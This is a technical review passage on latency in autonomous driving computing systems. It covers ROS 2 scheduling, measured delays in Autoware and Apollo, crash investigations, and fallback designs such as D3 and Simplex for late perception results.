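The test used one core of a Raspberry Pi and seven simulated sensor tasks. A motion-sensor task needed 1 ms, but a 16 ms camera task could start just before it and delay it. With a small allowance for scheduling work, the motion-sensor task's bound was 18.7 ms, within its 30 ms period. The default executor skipped up to about 10% of runs in some tests. The modified executor skipped none, and the measured times stayed within the bounds.

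With these response times, engineers can apply the Σ (T + R) formula to ROS 2 chains. Teper and colleagues calculated bounds for thousands of artificial chains, and most were lower with the modified executor than with the default one, some by almost 90%. The bounds rose for some chains with low-priority tasks, because those tasks now wait for all the others. In a simulated version of Autoware, latency from the LiDAR to the collision check was 2.6 times as long with the default executor as with the modified one.

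The theory fully covers only tasks that run on timers. Teper and colleagues only sketch an extension to message-triggered tasks, which are common in ROS 2. Their tests did not run neural networks on a GPU. If a task has to wait for GPU inference, its response-time bound depends on a bound for that inference, which is hard to establish because GPU scheduling is undocumented.

### The cost of worst-case budgets

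One objection to worst-case budgets is that they waste computing power. In the Orin's worst run, the slowest frame took 4.4 times as long as the median, so a budget that covered it would leave more than three-quarters of the reserved time unused on a typical frame. A developer could use that time to run a larger, more accurate network. Such a network can detect obstacles much sooner, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' braking simulations, and this may prevent more collisions than a guarantee that covers rare slow frames.

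Some schedulers therefore use recent measurements instead of a fixed worst case. *DARIS* (2025), which schedules several networks on one GPU, estimates each network's running time as the slowest of its last five runs. This worked well in most cases in one GPU configuration, but in the configuration with the most missed deadlines, the networks often took longer than estimated. Such an estimate can help keep a GPU busy, but it can't guarantee that an emergency-braking command arrives on time.

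Another option is a network that does a fixed amount of work per frame. Every frame then takes nearly the same time, so a worst-case budget wastes very little. Such a network can still save work by skipping empty parts of the scene. Que and colleagues compared networks that skip these parts. SparseOcc does an amount of work that depends on the image, and its slowest frame took 2.75 times the median. OPUS always processes the same number of points, and its slowest frame took only 1.11 times the median.

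The branch-free aviation network does a fixed amount of work, yet its inference time varied by a factor of three. Such a network also has to run on hardware with predictable timing, which can mean losing speed and accuracy. In FALCON, the KR260 was too slow for the full pipeline, and its 8-bit version of the network scored 29.9 for accuracy, compared with 32.2 at full precision.

For most perception tasks, a car is probably better off with a larger network that is occasionally late. Emergency braking is different because a single late result can matter. A small network that does a fixed amount of work, with its own processor and a worst-case time budget, could handle braking while larger networks share the rest of the computer.

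## Latency measured in complete driving systems and on the road

In *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024) ran Autoware on two computers and traced data from the LiDAR input to the final driving command. They found that a driving system can spend more time waiting than computing, as the worst-case formula for unsynchronised stages suggests.

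One computer had a 16-core AMD processor and the other a 32-core Arm processor with a lower clock speed. Both had an RTX A6000, a powerful workstation GPU. A separate machine simulated a two-minute drive through Tokyo, and each result covers 100 drives. The researchers installed Autoware in three ways: directly on Linux, in one container (a package that isolates software from the rest of the system), and in eight containers, one for each part of the software.

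| Processor | Installation | Median | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Directly on Linux | 199 ms | 516 ms | 1,438 ms |
| AMD | One container | 184 ms | 301 ms | 554 ms |
| AMD | Eight containers | 171 ms | 383 ms | 903 ms |
| Arm | Directly on Linux | 242 ms | 537 ms | 1,389 ms |
| Arm | One container | 252 ms | 390 ms | 607 ms |
| Arm | Eight containers | 244 ms | 405 ms | 1,169 ms |

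On the AMD computer without containers, data spent an average of 134 ms waiting for timers, 53 ms in computation and 8 ms moving between programs. Waiting made up 69% of the latency, although only three of the 17 steps on this path run on timers. A processor twice as fast would save about 26 ms of the 195 ms total. On the Arm computer, computation took 135 of 259 ms, so a faster processor would help more.

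Running everything in one container cut the AMD computer's 99th-percentile latency by 215 ms, with the same software, scheduler and GPU. A test of a single neural network would not show this large effect. Part of the reason may be that CPU use varied much less with one container than without containers, when it ranged between about 50 and 90%.

The traced path runs through localization and planning but not object detection, so these figures don't measure how soon the car would brake for a pedestrian. The streets were also empty, because the researchers couldn't reproduce traffic identically on each drive. The car could complete its route with a median latency twice the usual 100 ms target because a controller can follow a planned trajectory between updates.

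Sending messages between programs accounted for only about 4% of the latency, partly because the messages were small (1 to 128 kB). In a separate test on the Arm computer, a 128 kB message took 0.2 ms to travel to another program and back, while an 8 MB message, the size of some raw camera images, took 17 ms. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that ROS 2 converts sensor data into a message, packs it into bytes and reverses both steps at the other end. At high data rates, packing and copying account for most of the communication overhead.

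*Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports much lower latencies for Autoware. It used the Autoware reference benchmark, which simulates the application, and measured the path from the LiDARs to the collision estimator. With the default executor, latency stayed within 100 ms. Scheduling by urgency kept the worst case below 25 ms, a 63% reduction, which implies a default worst case of roughly 68 ms. The benchmark is useful for comparing schedulers, but it doesn't measure how long real networks would take on a busy street.

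### Object detection in Apollo and Autoware

In *ADPerf* (2025), Pham, Costa and colleagues timed the part that Betz and colleagues left out. They used a desktop computer with a 16-core AMD processor and an RTX 3090 GPU. Apollo version 7 processed recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, while Autoware drove in simulated traffic.

In Apollo, detecting objects in a LiDAR scan took an average of 116 ms. Camera detection took 8 ms, and merging the results took 4 ms. Because Apollo waits for the LiDAR result before merging, the fast camera detector does little to shorten the response. Autoware's LiDAR detection averaged 128 ms. The paper gives no tail percentiles for either system, but between 71 and 79% of Apollo's times were within 20 ms of the median.

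Apollo's detection time rose with the number of detections, n. The straight line that fits the measurements best is

detection time ≈ 101 ms + 0.79 ms × n

A scene with 50 detections would therefore take about 140 ms to process, and Apollo needs most of that time even on an empty road. Fewer than 0.3% of the recorded scans had more than 50 detections, so the data provide little evidence about latency on very crowded streets.

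The recordings contained 20 scans a second, twice Apollo's default rate, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them. Dropping old scans is sensible, as the PP-DNN results showed, but the detector must still finish processing one scan before it takes the next. A pedestrian who appears just after the detector takes a scan may therefore go undetected for about 232 ms, twice the average detection time.

Pham and colleagues also modelled what happens without dropping. If scans arrive at random moments and processing times vary randomly too, the average number of scans in the system is

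u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of time that the detector is busy. In one case, the model's detector could handle 10.5 scans a second and received 10, so u was about 0.95. The formula gives 20 scans in the system, and at 10 scans a second each would take two seconds to get through. A detector that is fast enough on average can therefore still be far too slow. The model exaggerates the problem, because real LiDAR scans arrive at regular intervals and Apollo's processing times vary less than the model assumes.

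Calculating throughput from latency is risky, as the Autoware figures show. Pham and colleagues convert the 128 ms average latency into a capacity of 7.8 scans a second. At Autoware's default rate of 10 scans a second, a system with that capacity would drop 22% of scans, but the measured rate was only 6.8%. One possible explanation is that Autoware starts on a new scan before it has finished the last one.

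### A simulated car that stopped for good

Small increases in detection time can affect the rest of the system. Pham and colleagues added obstacles or stray points to recorded LiDAR scans and ran two detectors on them outside the driving software. Extra obstacles slowed CenterPoint, the type of detector in Autoware, by 11.5 ms on average. PointPillars, which Apollo uses, was more sensitive to stray points. They estimated that at most two consecutive scans would be lost, and the resulting errors in predicted paths were small, averaging up to 0.24 m.

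In a test with the whole of Autoware, the car had to change lanes within 60 m. It did so in 30 seconds in the original scenario, but with four more vehicles in the next lane, it stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe to do so. The share of scans that took more than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%.

Pham and colleagues trace the failure to the tracker, which drops any object it hasn't detected for over a second. When the object reappears, the tracker has no history for it, so the software predicts its path badly and has to replan repeatedly.

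This explanation is plausible but not proven. At 10 scans a second, the tracker drops an object only after about ten consecutive scans without it. If 23% of scans were lost independently, ten in a row would occur about four times in ten million, so the slow scans must have come in long runs, or something else contributed. The extra vehicles also made the lane change harder. Repeating the test with the same vehicles and a faster GPU would separate the effect of slow processing from that of the harder lane change.

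### Frames that disappear from the statistics

A dropped frame has no latency, so it may not appear in a latency table. Apollo could drop half its scans and still have an acceptable 99th-percentile latency for the rest. Latency figures should therefore include the share of dropped frames and the longest gap between results.

Tracing tools differ in whether they can follow individual messages. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) compares two tools that researchers use with Autoware. Autoware_Perf can't follow individual messages, so it measures the latency of each step separately and combines the distributions mathematically. CARET follows the flow of messages and detects those that never arrive. According to Yano and Azumi, a third tool, TILDE, tracks the age of each message's data and detects missed deadlines while the system runs.

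Combining latency distributions measured separately for each step can hide a long tail in the total. Suppose two steps each take 50 ms in 99% of frames and 250 ms in the other 1%. If their slow frames are independent, both steps are slow in only one frame in 10,000, and the 99.9th percentile of the total is 300 ms. If crowded scenes slow both steps in the same frames, each step's distribution is unchanged, but the total is 500 ms in one frame in 100, which raises the 99.9th percentile to 500 ms.

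### Three months with a robotaxi fleet

Measurements from real traffic are rare. The most detailed come from a 2019 study of test cars run by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covers 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving over three months. The cars were Level 4, meaning they could drive without human help within set limits. Each had an Intel Xeon server processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and much of the software didn't yet use neural networks.

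Perception took 74% of the computing system's response time, mostly to process LiDAR data. Nearby objects reflect more laser points than distant ones, so they slowed perception more, especially when they were close together or spread across the road ahead. The longest latencies typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents, much as they did for UniAD in simulation.

The LiDAR produced a scan every 100 ms. Once LiDAR perception took longer than that, the total response time rose much more steeply, because late processing of one scan delayed the modules that needed the result and the processing of the next scan. The 100 ms threshold in these cars comes from the scan rate, so with a LiDAR running at 20 scans a second, the steeper rise would presumably begin at about 50 ms.

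Late scans came either a few at a time or in runs of more than 100, or over ten seconds of late results. One run of 100 every hour would give a miss rate of less than 0.3%. Such runs undermine any calculation that treats late frames as independent events, including the one by Dehler and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues report several emergency stops that they attribute to slow LiDAR perception. In one, an SUV crossed an intersection at high speed just as the test car was about to enter it. The test car recognised the SUV within one scan interval (100 ms) and braked hard, and the researchers believe that slightly slower perception would have led to a collision. The incident illustrates how latency matters on a real road, but the recognition was hardly slow, and the SUV's speed probably mattered more.

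### The safety score

Zhao and colleagues concluded that average, maximum and tail latency are all poor measures of safety, because the same delay can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. They proposed a score for each frame that compares the response time t with the time available, θ:

score = σ[α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] if t < θ

score = η[α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] otherwise

In *Safety Score*, a shorter version from 2020, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues define θ as the longest time the car can take to respond and still avoid hitting another vehicle. They derive the formula from RSS. α and β depend on the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles, σ is a reward for being early, and η is a penalty for being late. Each module's contribution to the response time t grows faster once its latency passes the module's own threshold, which is 100 ms for LiDAR perception, so t isn't just the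 sum of the modules' latencies.

Suppose α is 0, β is 10, σ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, and the car has 0.5 seconds to respond. These values of σ and η give the curve that the researchers consider realistic. A response after 0.3 seconds scores 0.1, and one after 0.7 seconds scores −0.2. The penalty for being late is twice the reward for being equally early, so a designer gains more by speeding up dangerous frames than by improving frames that are already fast enough.

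The score has no threshold between safe and unsafe, and scores from two companies aren't comparable because developers choose σ and η themselves. The score is also an average, so in the example two early frames cancel out one late frame, which may be the one that leads to a crash. The proposal's comparison between t and θ is more useful, and a developer could report how often, and for how many frames in a row, t exceeds θ.

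The fleet study also describes a scheduler that moves work between the CPU and GPU when perception falls behind. It acts only after 100 consecutive late scans, and a car moving at 10 m/s would travel 100 m in that time.

### Two paths in a low-speed vehicle

*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes small passenger vehicles that drove at up to about 5.6 m/s (20 km/h). In normal driving, a "proactive" path used cameras, perception and planning to avoid obstacles in good time. Computing latency on this path averaged 164 ms, close to the best case of 149 ms, but was occasionally much higher.

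A separate "reactive" path, with a latency of about 30 ms, sent radar and sonar signals almost directly to the vehicle's controller and could stop the vehicle in an emergency. At 5.6 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 3.9 m to stop. Computing latency adds 0.9 m to this distance on the proactive path and 0.2 m on the reactive path.

The saving over an average frame is therefore only about 0.7 m. The reactive path helps most when the proactive one is very slow or has missed the obstacle. The design is hard to scale up because a car at motorway speed has to brake for objects 50 m or more away, and at that distance a simple sensor rule would often react to harmless objects.

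### What developers disclose

*A look under our trunk* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes the company's current onboard computer. Custom chips process raw sensor data, including images from 13 cameras, and the computer's total computing power has grown twentyfold in eight years. The car's liquid cooling system also cools the computer so that it can maintain its performance in the heat of Phoenix.

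The company writes that it has "significantly lowered" its "pixels-to-actuation" latency by optimizing "across every percentile". This is the right quantity to work on, since it covers the whole path and includes the tail. The post's text and captions give no value in milliseconds before or after the improvement, and they don't specify whether "actuation" means the command to the brakes or the moment the brakes engage.

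Waymo's computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other fails. Another Waymo page describes what seems to be an older arrangement, in which a secondary computer runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop. Sharing the work makes better use of the hardware, but the August post doesn't specify how much latency rises when one half has to do everything.

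Waymo publishes one latency figure, for the connection between its cars and remote assistants. The median one-way delay in the US is about 150 ms, according to a Waymo post from February 2026. The assistants advise the car, but its onboard computer makes the real-time driving decisions, so this delay doesn't measure how quickly a Waymo brakes.

NVIDIA gives a latency of 160 to 190 ms from pixels to trajectory for Alpamayo 2 Edge on DRIVE AGX Thor. This range appears in an AI-generated summary with a warning to verify important information. The summary doesn't specify a percentile, what other software was running, or whether the range includes the time to generate a written explanation.

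The last point could make a large difference. According to *英伟达博客发声*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, the language part of the model has about 2.45 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's deployment process converts the model to 8-bit numbers. At the bandwidth assumed earlier for Thor, a 20-token explanation would then take at least 180 ms without the draft network, about as long as the whole range.

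### Why 190 ms can be acceptable

Alpamayo 2 Edge misses the 100 ms target by a wide margin, and in several simulations cars with direct control began to fail at delays of 150 to 200 ms. But Alpamayo 2 Edge outputs a trajectory instead of direct control commands. The same article describes this trajectory as 64 points at intervals of 0.1 seconds, covering 6.4 seconds. If it arrives 190 ms after the images, the car has already passed the first point and nearly reached the second. A fast controller can follow the other 62 using fresh measurements of the car's motion.

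The model also receives 22 images from six cameras, some up to two seconds old. The images in a single run therefore show how objects are moving, which may reduce the need to wait for several detections before braking.

A sudden hazard leaves less time to respond. If the computer processes one set of images at a time, its response to a pedestrian who appears just after a capture could take 380 ms, twice the latency. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, braking has to begin within 570 ms if the pedestrian appears 20 m away, which leaves 190 ms for the brakes to respond. At 15 m the limit is 210 ms, and even a system that met the 100 ms rule would probably miss it because of brake lag.

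NVIDIA's position has changed quickly. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* still described the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", which developers could use to train smaller models for the car. Alpamayo 2 Edge is one of these smaller models, and its figure is useful because developers can check it by running the model on the same chip.

The Honda computer is one of the few production systems with a published latency between clear start and end points, and even that figure comes from stationary tests. For most cars on the road, outsiders don't know the median latency, let alone how it changes in dense traffic, on a hot day or after a hardware fault. Companies have some reason to keep latency figures secret, since they could help competitors, but publishing the 99.9th percentile and the longest run of late frames, measured between stated points, would reveal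 little about how the software works.

### Crash investigations

Crash reports sometimes contain timing data that companies don't otherwise publish. In the best-known case, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

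| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | LiDAR detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
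| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0 s | The car hit her at 39 mph |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the radar first detected her. By the stopping formula, with braking of 7 m/s², it had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach her. The system therefore had about 4.2 seconds to decide, far longer than any of the median latencies measured in Autoware or Apollo. A computer that responded 100 ms faster almost certainly wouldn't have saved her.

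Most of the delay came from how the software made decisions. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept treating her as newly detected even though she was steadily crossing the road. The design also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Autoware's tracker lost history in a similar way in a simulation by Pham and colleagues, but they attributed the loss to slow detection.

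Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason, and it relied on the human operator to step in. When the pause began, the car could no longer stop in time, but full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management.

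Uber later removed the pause and changed how the software tracked objects. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This gain, which came from changes to the software's rules, is more than ten times the average latency of the Honda computer.

Another crash from the same month shows that a car can fail to respond for reasons other than latency. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged steered out of its lane and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB found that the car gave no collision warning and didn't brake automatically because its collision-avoidance system wasn't designed to detect that kind of barrier and didn't detect it. Faster inference would not have made the system detect the barrier.

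To separate these causes, investigators need to know what would shorten each delay. A faster computer shortens inference but not a one-second timer. A higher frame rate shortens the wait imposed by a rule that requires three frames, but lower latency alone doesn't.

The published Uber timeline doesn't list the computing time of each stage, so its entries could include a modest computing delay without showing it. Such a delay matters little when the software had seconds to spare, but it would matter a great deal if a pedestrian stepped out 15 m ahead. To investigate that kind of crash, the NTSB would need the capture time of the sensor data behind each command, each stage's start and finish times, and a record of every frame the software dropped.

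## What the vehicle does when a result is late

When a perception result misses its deadline, the car must still act within a fraction of a second. It can continue with the previous result, stop, or do something in between. Milder responses barely disturb the journey, but they depend on little having changed on the road since the last good result. Stronger responses are less dependent on this, but they slow the journey and can surprise the driver behind.

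### Reusing the last result or skipping the frame

The mildest response is to reuse the last output, shifted to allow for the car's own movement. Suppose the last good result showed a parked van 20 m ahead and the next one, due 100 ms later, is missing. At 50 km/h the car has moved 1.4 m, so the software places the van at 18.6 m. FALCON's watchdog reuses its map this way. The method works well for stationary objects, and for moving ones if the software also extrapolates their velocity. But it misses a pedestrian who first appears in the lost frame, because the old output doesn't include them.

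The stopping formula gives a rough limit on how many frames in a row a car can lose:

lost frames ≤ (L_max − L) / T

L_max is the bound from the stopping formula, L is the time the car normally needs (including brake lag), and T is the time between frames. Suppose L is 0.4 seconds and T is 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, L_max is 0.57 seconds, so the car can lose one frame. At 30 km/h with a pedestrian 15 m ahead, L_max is 1.28 seconds, so it can lose eight. Steering stability sets a separate limit on consecutive misses.

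Skipping the frame means abandoning the late computation and starting on the newest image. This stops delays from piling up, but it can delay detection more than waiting would. If a result would have been 40 ms late, the vehicle detects a new pedestrian 40 ms late by waiting for it, but 100 ms late by skipping to the next frame. And if every inference takes 120 ms against a 100 ms deadline, a rule that always abandons late computations never produces a result.

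### Interruptible networks

An ordinary detector produces no detections until its last layer finishes. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2025) modifies the YOLOv9 detector so that the car can interrupt it and still get a list of objects. It gives the detector up to 15 partial exits, where a small extra piece of network turns intermediate values into detections.

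This makes the detector an anytime algorithm, one that has a valid answer whenever it has to stop. A contract algorithm needs to know its time budget before it starts, and may have no answer if interrupted earlier. The difference matters when a delay is unexpected, for example when another program's memory traffic causes it.

On an A100 data-centre GPU, the unmodified medium-sized network took about 10 ms to run. With early exits, the longest wait for the next exit was between 1.6 and 4.4 ms, depending on the version. Adding 15 exits to the ordinary layout lowered its final average precision only slightly, from 67.6 to 67.3 points, but increased the size of the weights from 39 to 85 MB. Its first good exit comes only after about a third of the network has run. A rearranged layout reaches a good exit much sooner, but its final average precision is 65.7 points.

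An early exit uses the new image, so unlike a reused output, it can include a pedestrian who has just appeared. But it finds fewer objects than the full network, and more time is guaranteed to give better results only on average over many images.

Kuhse and colleagues distinguish two ways to interrupt a network. In "soft" interruption, the network computes the exit after the stop signal, so the car waits a little longer for the result. In "hard" interruption, a result must already be available when the signal arrives, so the network computes every exit as it reaches it and discards most of them. With many exits, this can require more computation than the rest of the network. The reported accuracy curves use the soft method and don't include the computation for unused exits.

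GPUs make interruption harder still. The CPU normally queues all the network's kernels at once, and NVIDIA's software has no way to cancel kernels already in the queue. A developer can split the network into chunks and check for a stop signal between them, but this makes a complete run slower. An interruptible network may therefore miss more deadlines than the ordinary one it replaces, although each miss does less harm.

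### Switching to a faster model

When time is short, the software can run a smaller network instead of interrupting a large one. Gog and colleagues used five detectors from the EfficientDet family. The fastest, EDet2, took 20 ms and scored 39.6 points of mean average precision, while the slowest, EDet6, took 262 ms and scored 51.7.

Switching to a smaller network helps with the following frames but does little for the late one, because the small network has to start again from the image. To avoid that delay, a car can run both networks at once and use the small one's result if the large one is late. However, the two networks then compete for the GPU and memory, which makes the large one more likely to be late.

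The choice of detector also depends on speed and distance. In a test with a real vehicle and a replica pedestrian, EDet6 detected the pedestrian from 72 m and EDet2 from only 40 m. Gog and colleagues calculate that a car at 7 m/s needs 7.66 m to stop with EDet2 and 11.14 m with EDet6, so it must use EDet2 if the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. At 17 m/s it needs 43.43 m to stop with EDet2, which is more than that detector's range, so it must use EDet6.

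The two distances for EDet2 imply braking of about 3.4 m/s² and a response time of about 0.07 seconds. With the same braking, the distance for EDet6 implies a response time of 0.57 seconds. That is a little over twice EDet6's inference time, which would make sense if the pedestrian appears just after the detector has started on an image and is only detected in the next one. EDet2's response time is about three and a half times its inference time, but only about 50 ms longer. The response times therefore seem to leave out planning, control and brake lag.

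By the paper's figures, the car with EDet6 would also stop within 12 m, with 0.86 m to spare. The conclusion is probably still right, because the shortest planning time the paper considers, 125 ms, would add 0.88 m to the stopping distance. The motorway-style case is weaker, because at an emergency braking rate of 8 m/s², a car at 17 m/s with EDet2 would stop in about 19 m, well within the detector's range.

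### D3: deadlines set from the scene

D3 stands for "dynamic deadline-driven". It was an early attempt to combine these responses in one driving system and let the scene decide how much time each computation gets. It works in four steps:

1. A program called the deadline policy uses the car's speed and the positions of other road users to set an end-to-end deadline.
2. The policy divides this time among the modules.
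3. Each module picks the most accurate method that normally finishes in its share.
4. If a module is late anyway, an exception handler takes over. This is a short routine that quickly releases a substitute, such as the last plan shifted to the car's current position.

Downstream modules receive notice of the missed deadline and can start with incomplete input. In one example, the planner waits 30 ms for the traffic-light detector and then plans using only the obstacle data. This keeps the plan on time, but it is safe only if the car stores the light's last detected state or treats a missing result as red.

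The handler can abort the late computation or let it continue in the background. Continuing uses more processing power, but the next frame can then build on the accurate result instead of the substitute, so one late result doesn't degrade all the later ones.

Gog and colleagues built D3 into software called ERDOS and used it to run their own driving system, Pylot. Handlers started about 0.1 ms after a miss. On a simulated 50 km drive, 0.6% of end-to-end results missed their deadline without handlers, and none did with them. With handlers, though, meeting the deadline means only that the car received some output in time, and that output could be an old plan.

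### 50 km of simulated driving

The main experiment drove Pylot through 50 km of difficult scenarios in CARLA and counted collisions under four ways of running the same modules.

| How the modules run | Collisions |
|---|---|
| At fixed intervals based on worst-case execution times | 78 |
| Whenever their input arrives, with no enforced deadline | 36 |
| With the best of five fixed deadlines, enforced by handlers | 34 |
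| With deadlines that change with the scene | 25 |

Collisions fell by 68%, from 78 to 25. Starting each module when its input arrived, which involves no deadlines, avoided 42 of those 53 collisions. It helped because fixed intervals based on the slowest possible run make data wait longer between stages. Adding an enforced fixed deadline avoided only two more collisions.

Changing the deadline avoided another nine collisions. This is the number that bears on D3's central idea, but it is uncertain, because a gap of nine or more would still arise about three times in ten if collisions were independent and the two methods equally safe. On the other hand, the fixed deadline was the best of five on this same drive, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. The experiment also let only the detector adapt, because testing every combination would have taken 100 days of simulation.

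The policy added the running time of the current configuration to the time needed for eight sensor readings, which are enough to predict another road user's path. It used this total and the car's speed to estimate the stopping distance, and it shortened the deadline if the car would end up close to someone. Gog and colleagues present it as a simple baseline, so a better policy might do more.

### The pedestrian behind the truck

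Two scenarios show why a single deadline is hard to choose. In the first, a pedestrian walks out from behind a truck and becomes visible 20 m ahead. The car can't stop in time and has to swerve. In the second, the car approaches a traffic jam where a motorcycle is partly hidden and vehicles in the next lane leave no room to swerve. The table gives the car's speed at impact.

| Deadline | Pedestrian, driving at 12 m/s | Pedestrian, driving at 13 m/s | Traffic jam, driving at 10 m/s |
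|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 8.8 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | No collision | 7.4 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 7.7 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 9.7 m/s | No collision |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 10 m/s | No collision |
| Changing (D3) | No collision | 8.7 m/s | No collision |

At 12 m/s, the car avoided the pedestrian with a 200 ms deadline but not with a 125 ms one. The 125 ms deadline left time only for the least accurate detector, which found the pedestrian at 12 m instead of 20 m. The car covers those 8 m in 0.67 seconds, so the shorter deadline saved 75 ms of response time but delayed detection by almost nine times as much. Above 200 ms, all the detectors found the pedestrian at 20 m, and longer response times led to collisions at higher speeds.

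In the traffic jam, accuracy matters more, because the car has to detect the half-hidden motorcycle from far away. None of the five fixed deadlines handled both scenarios at these speeds, but the changing deadline did.

Driving slightly slower helped just as much. At 11 m/s, the vehicle avoided the pedestrian at every setting. At 8 m/s, it avoided a collision in the traffic jam at every setting except 125 ms.

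### Handing over to a simpler channel

All the responses so far rely on a neural network or on its earlier output. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, adds a second channel that doesn't. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller only has to keep the system out of danger, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it doesn't need the same abilities as the high-performance controller.

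Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version that also catches late results. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides one chip into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network on ordinary Linux, while the other runs the monitor and the safe controller and handles the motor commands.

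The first test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. The monitor computes an index from the rod's angles and speeds. As long as the index is below 1, the safe controller can still recover the balance. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller, and it switches back only when the index falls below 0.1. This gap, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a new output, so a missed deadline can trigger the switch even while the rod is upright.

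The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms, so a problem should lead to a safe command within about 6 ms. The decision takes a few microseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest network round trip took 3.98 ms, just under the 4 ms period.

The second system was a small rover that drove along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. Its monitor used LiDAR distances to define three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100 ms LiDAR period.

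Both networks were tiny, ran on a CPU and finished on time in the measurements. The tests therefore show that the switch works after a push or a sudden obstacle, but they provide little evidence of how well it works when a network is late. A car's detector running on a busy GPU would be a much harder test of that.

### Simplex for obstacle detection

A car's safe channel has to find obstacles by itself, whereas balancing a rod requires only a few measured angles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a geometric LiDAR algorithm that separates obstacles from the road by looking for sharp changes in slope between neighbouring laser points. The algorithm can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but the car can brake without that distinction. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance.

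The monitor compares the two channels' results whenever either changes. The car brakes if the LiDAR channel finds an obstacle that the neural network has missed and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop. In 16 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data, 7,565 objects posed a collision risk. An automatic check matched all but 163 of them, and a manual inspection attributed those to inaccurate labels or to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into parts.

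The guarantee holds below a maximum speed, which is calculated by setting L to the worst-case latency in the same stopping formula. Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for their simulation, with braking of 7.5 m/s² and a latency of only 10 ms. The same algorithm takes 40 ms on one CPU core of a Jetson Xavier, and a car may wait 100 ms for the next LiDAR sweep. Together, these delays would lower the limit to about 16.8 m/s, which is still a useful speed.

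This check should catch late results as well as wrong ones, because a new obstacle won't be on the network's old list. However, the paper assumes that all data arrive on time and leaves timing to other work. The proof also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

False alarms are another weakness, because the LiDAR channel has no lane information and may brake for an object beside the road. A successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), lets the safety channel use the lane markings detected by the neural network. The channel then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

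In simulation, the researchers made the network miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone hit it in all ten runs, and neither Simplex version hit it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the older version kept stopping and completed only one of ten runs, while the new one completed seven.

In a separate test, the safety channel could report the obstacle to the planner and request a new plan before braking. With this change, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The published procedure sets no time limit for replanning, but a real car would need one.

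Bansal and colleagues prove that borrowing the lane markings is safe as long as lane detection and obstacle detection fail independently. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for wrong results, but it is doubtful for late ones. In the simulated car, one network produces both outputs, so a GPU stall delays both. The proof also requires that the safety channel not use anything obstacle detection depends on, which arguably includes a shared GPU.

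### How long the car can wait before switching

A backup has to take over while it can still prevent a collision. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 20 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h, braking must begin within 0.57 seconds, and brake lag uses 0.1 seconds of that. The LiDAR channel takes at most 0.14 seconds to produce a result. If it runs all the time, the car can wait up to 0.47 seconds for the neural network. If it starts only once the network is late, the car can wait only 0.33 seconds.

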